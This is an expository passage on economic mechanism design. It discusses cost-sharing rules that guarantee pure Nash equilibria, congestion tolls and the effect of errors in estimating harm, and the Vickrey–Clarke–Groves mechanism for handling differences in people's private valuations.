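Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that the only cost-sharing rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game built from given cost functions, whatever resources are available to each agent, are generalised weighted Shapley values. These values can be calculated from costs other than the true ones, unless the shares must add up to the true cost. All of these rules produce potential or weighted potential games. Earlier theorems covered only rules that recover the full cost, and proved that Shapley values were necessary only for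 a specially chosen worst-case cost function.

The theorem is about guarantees across a whole family of games. A single game can have a pure equilibrium without a potential, as the three colleagues' keyboard game does. But a designer who does not know in advance which resources the agents will be able to use gains nothing by looking outside potential games. The designer must still choose between recovering the cost and keeping the calculation short. With 30 agents on one resource, the Shapley formula has more than 500 million terms for each agent, while a marginal contribution needs only two values of the cost function.

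### What the designer has to know

Charging for harm is difficult if nobody knows how large the harm is. Lahkar and Mukherjee argue that variable prices require only the current harm, which economists have established methods of estimating, and not the harm at an efficient outcome that nobody has yet seen. Sandholm's road tolls require the number of drivers on each street and how delay there responds to traffic. He points to Singapore, which introduced congestion charges in 1975 and electronic collection in 1998, as evidence that a city can vary tolls by street and current traffic.

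Moderate errors in estimating the harm reduce the toll's benefit only slightly in Pigou's example. If the planner thinks the harm is half its true size, the toll is x/2, and two thirds of drivers use the narrow road. If the planner thinks it is twice its true size, one third use it. The average time is 0.778 in both cases, so the toll still achieves eight ninths of the possible saving. Grassi simulated a designer who prices the agents' costs instead of leaving them to the agents. A 10 percent error in all costs raised the loss by 0.001 percent, but putting one agent's cost at a third of its true value raised it by 33 percent.

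Differences between people are harder to handle. Sandholm assumes that private tastes only add a constant to the payoff from each action, so a delay harms everybody equally. If some drivers value an hour far more than others, the harm depends on who is on the road, and a traffic count does not show that.

The planner could ask people how much they value each option. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the planner uses these reports to assign people to options and charges each person for the harm that their presence does to the others. Each person then does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. Sandholm shows that in his setting the payments equal those under his variable prices, and that the method works even if total payoff is not concave. But the planner must collect a report from everyone, compute the best assignment and check that people follow it, since a driver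 assigned to a longer route may take the shorter one anyway.
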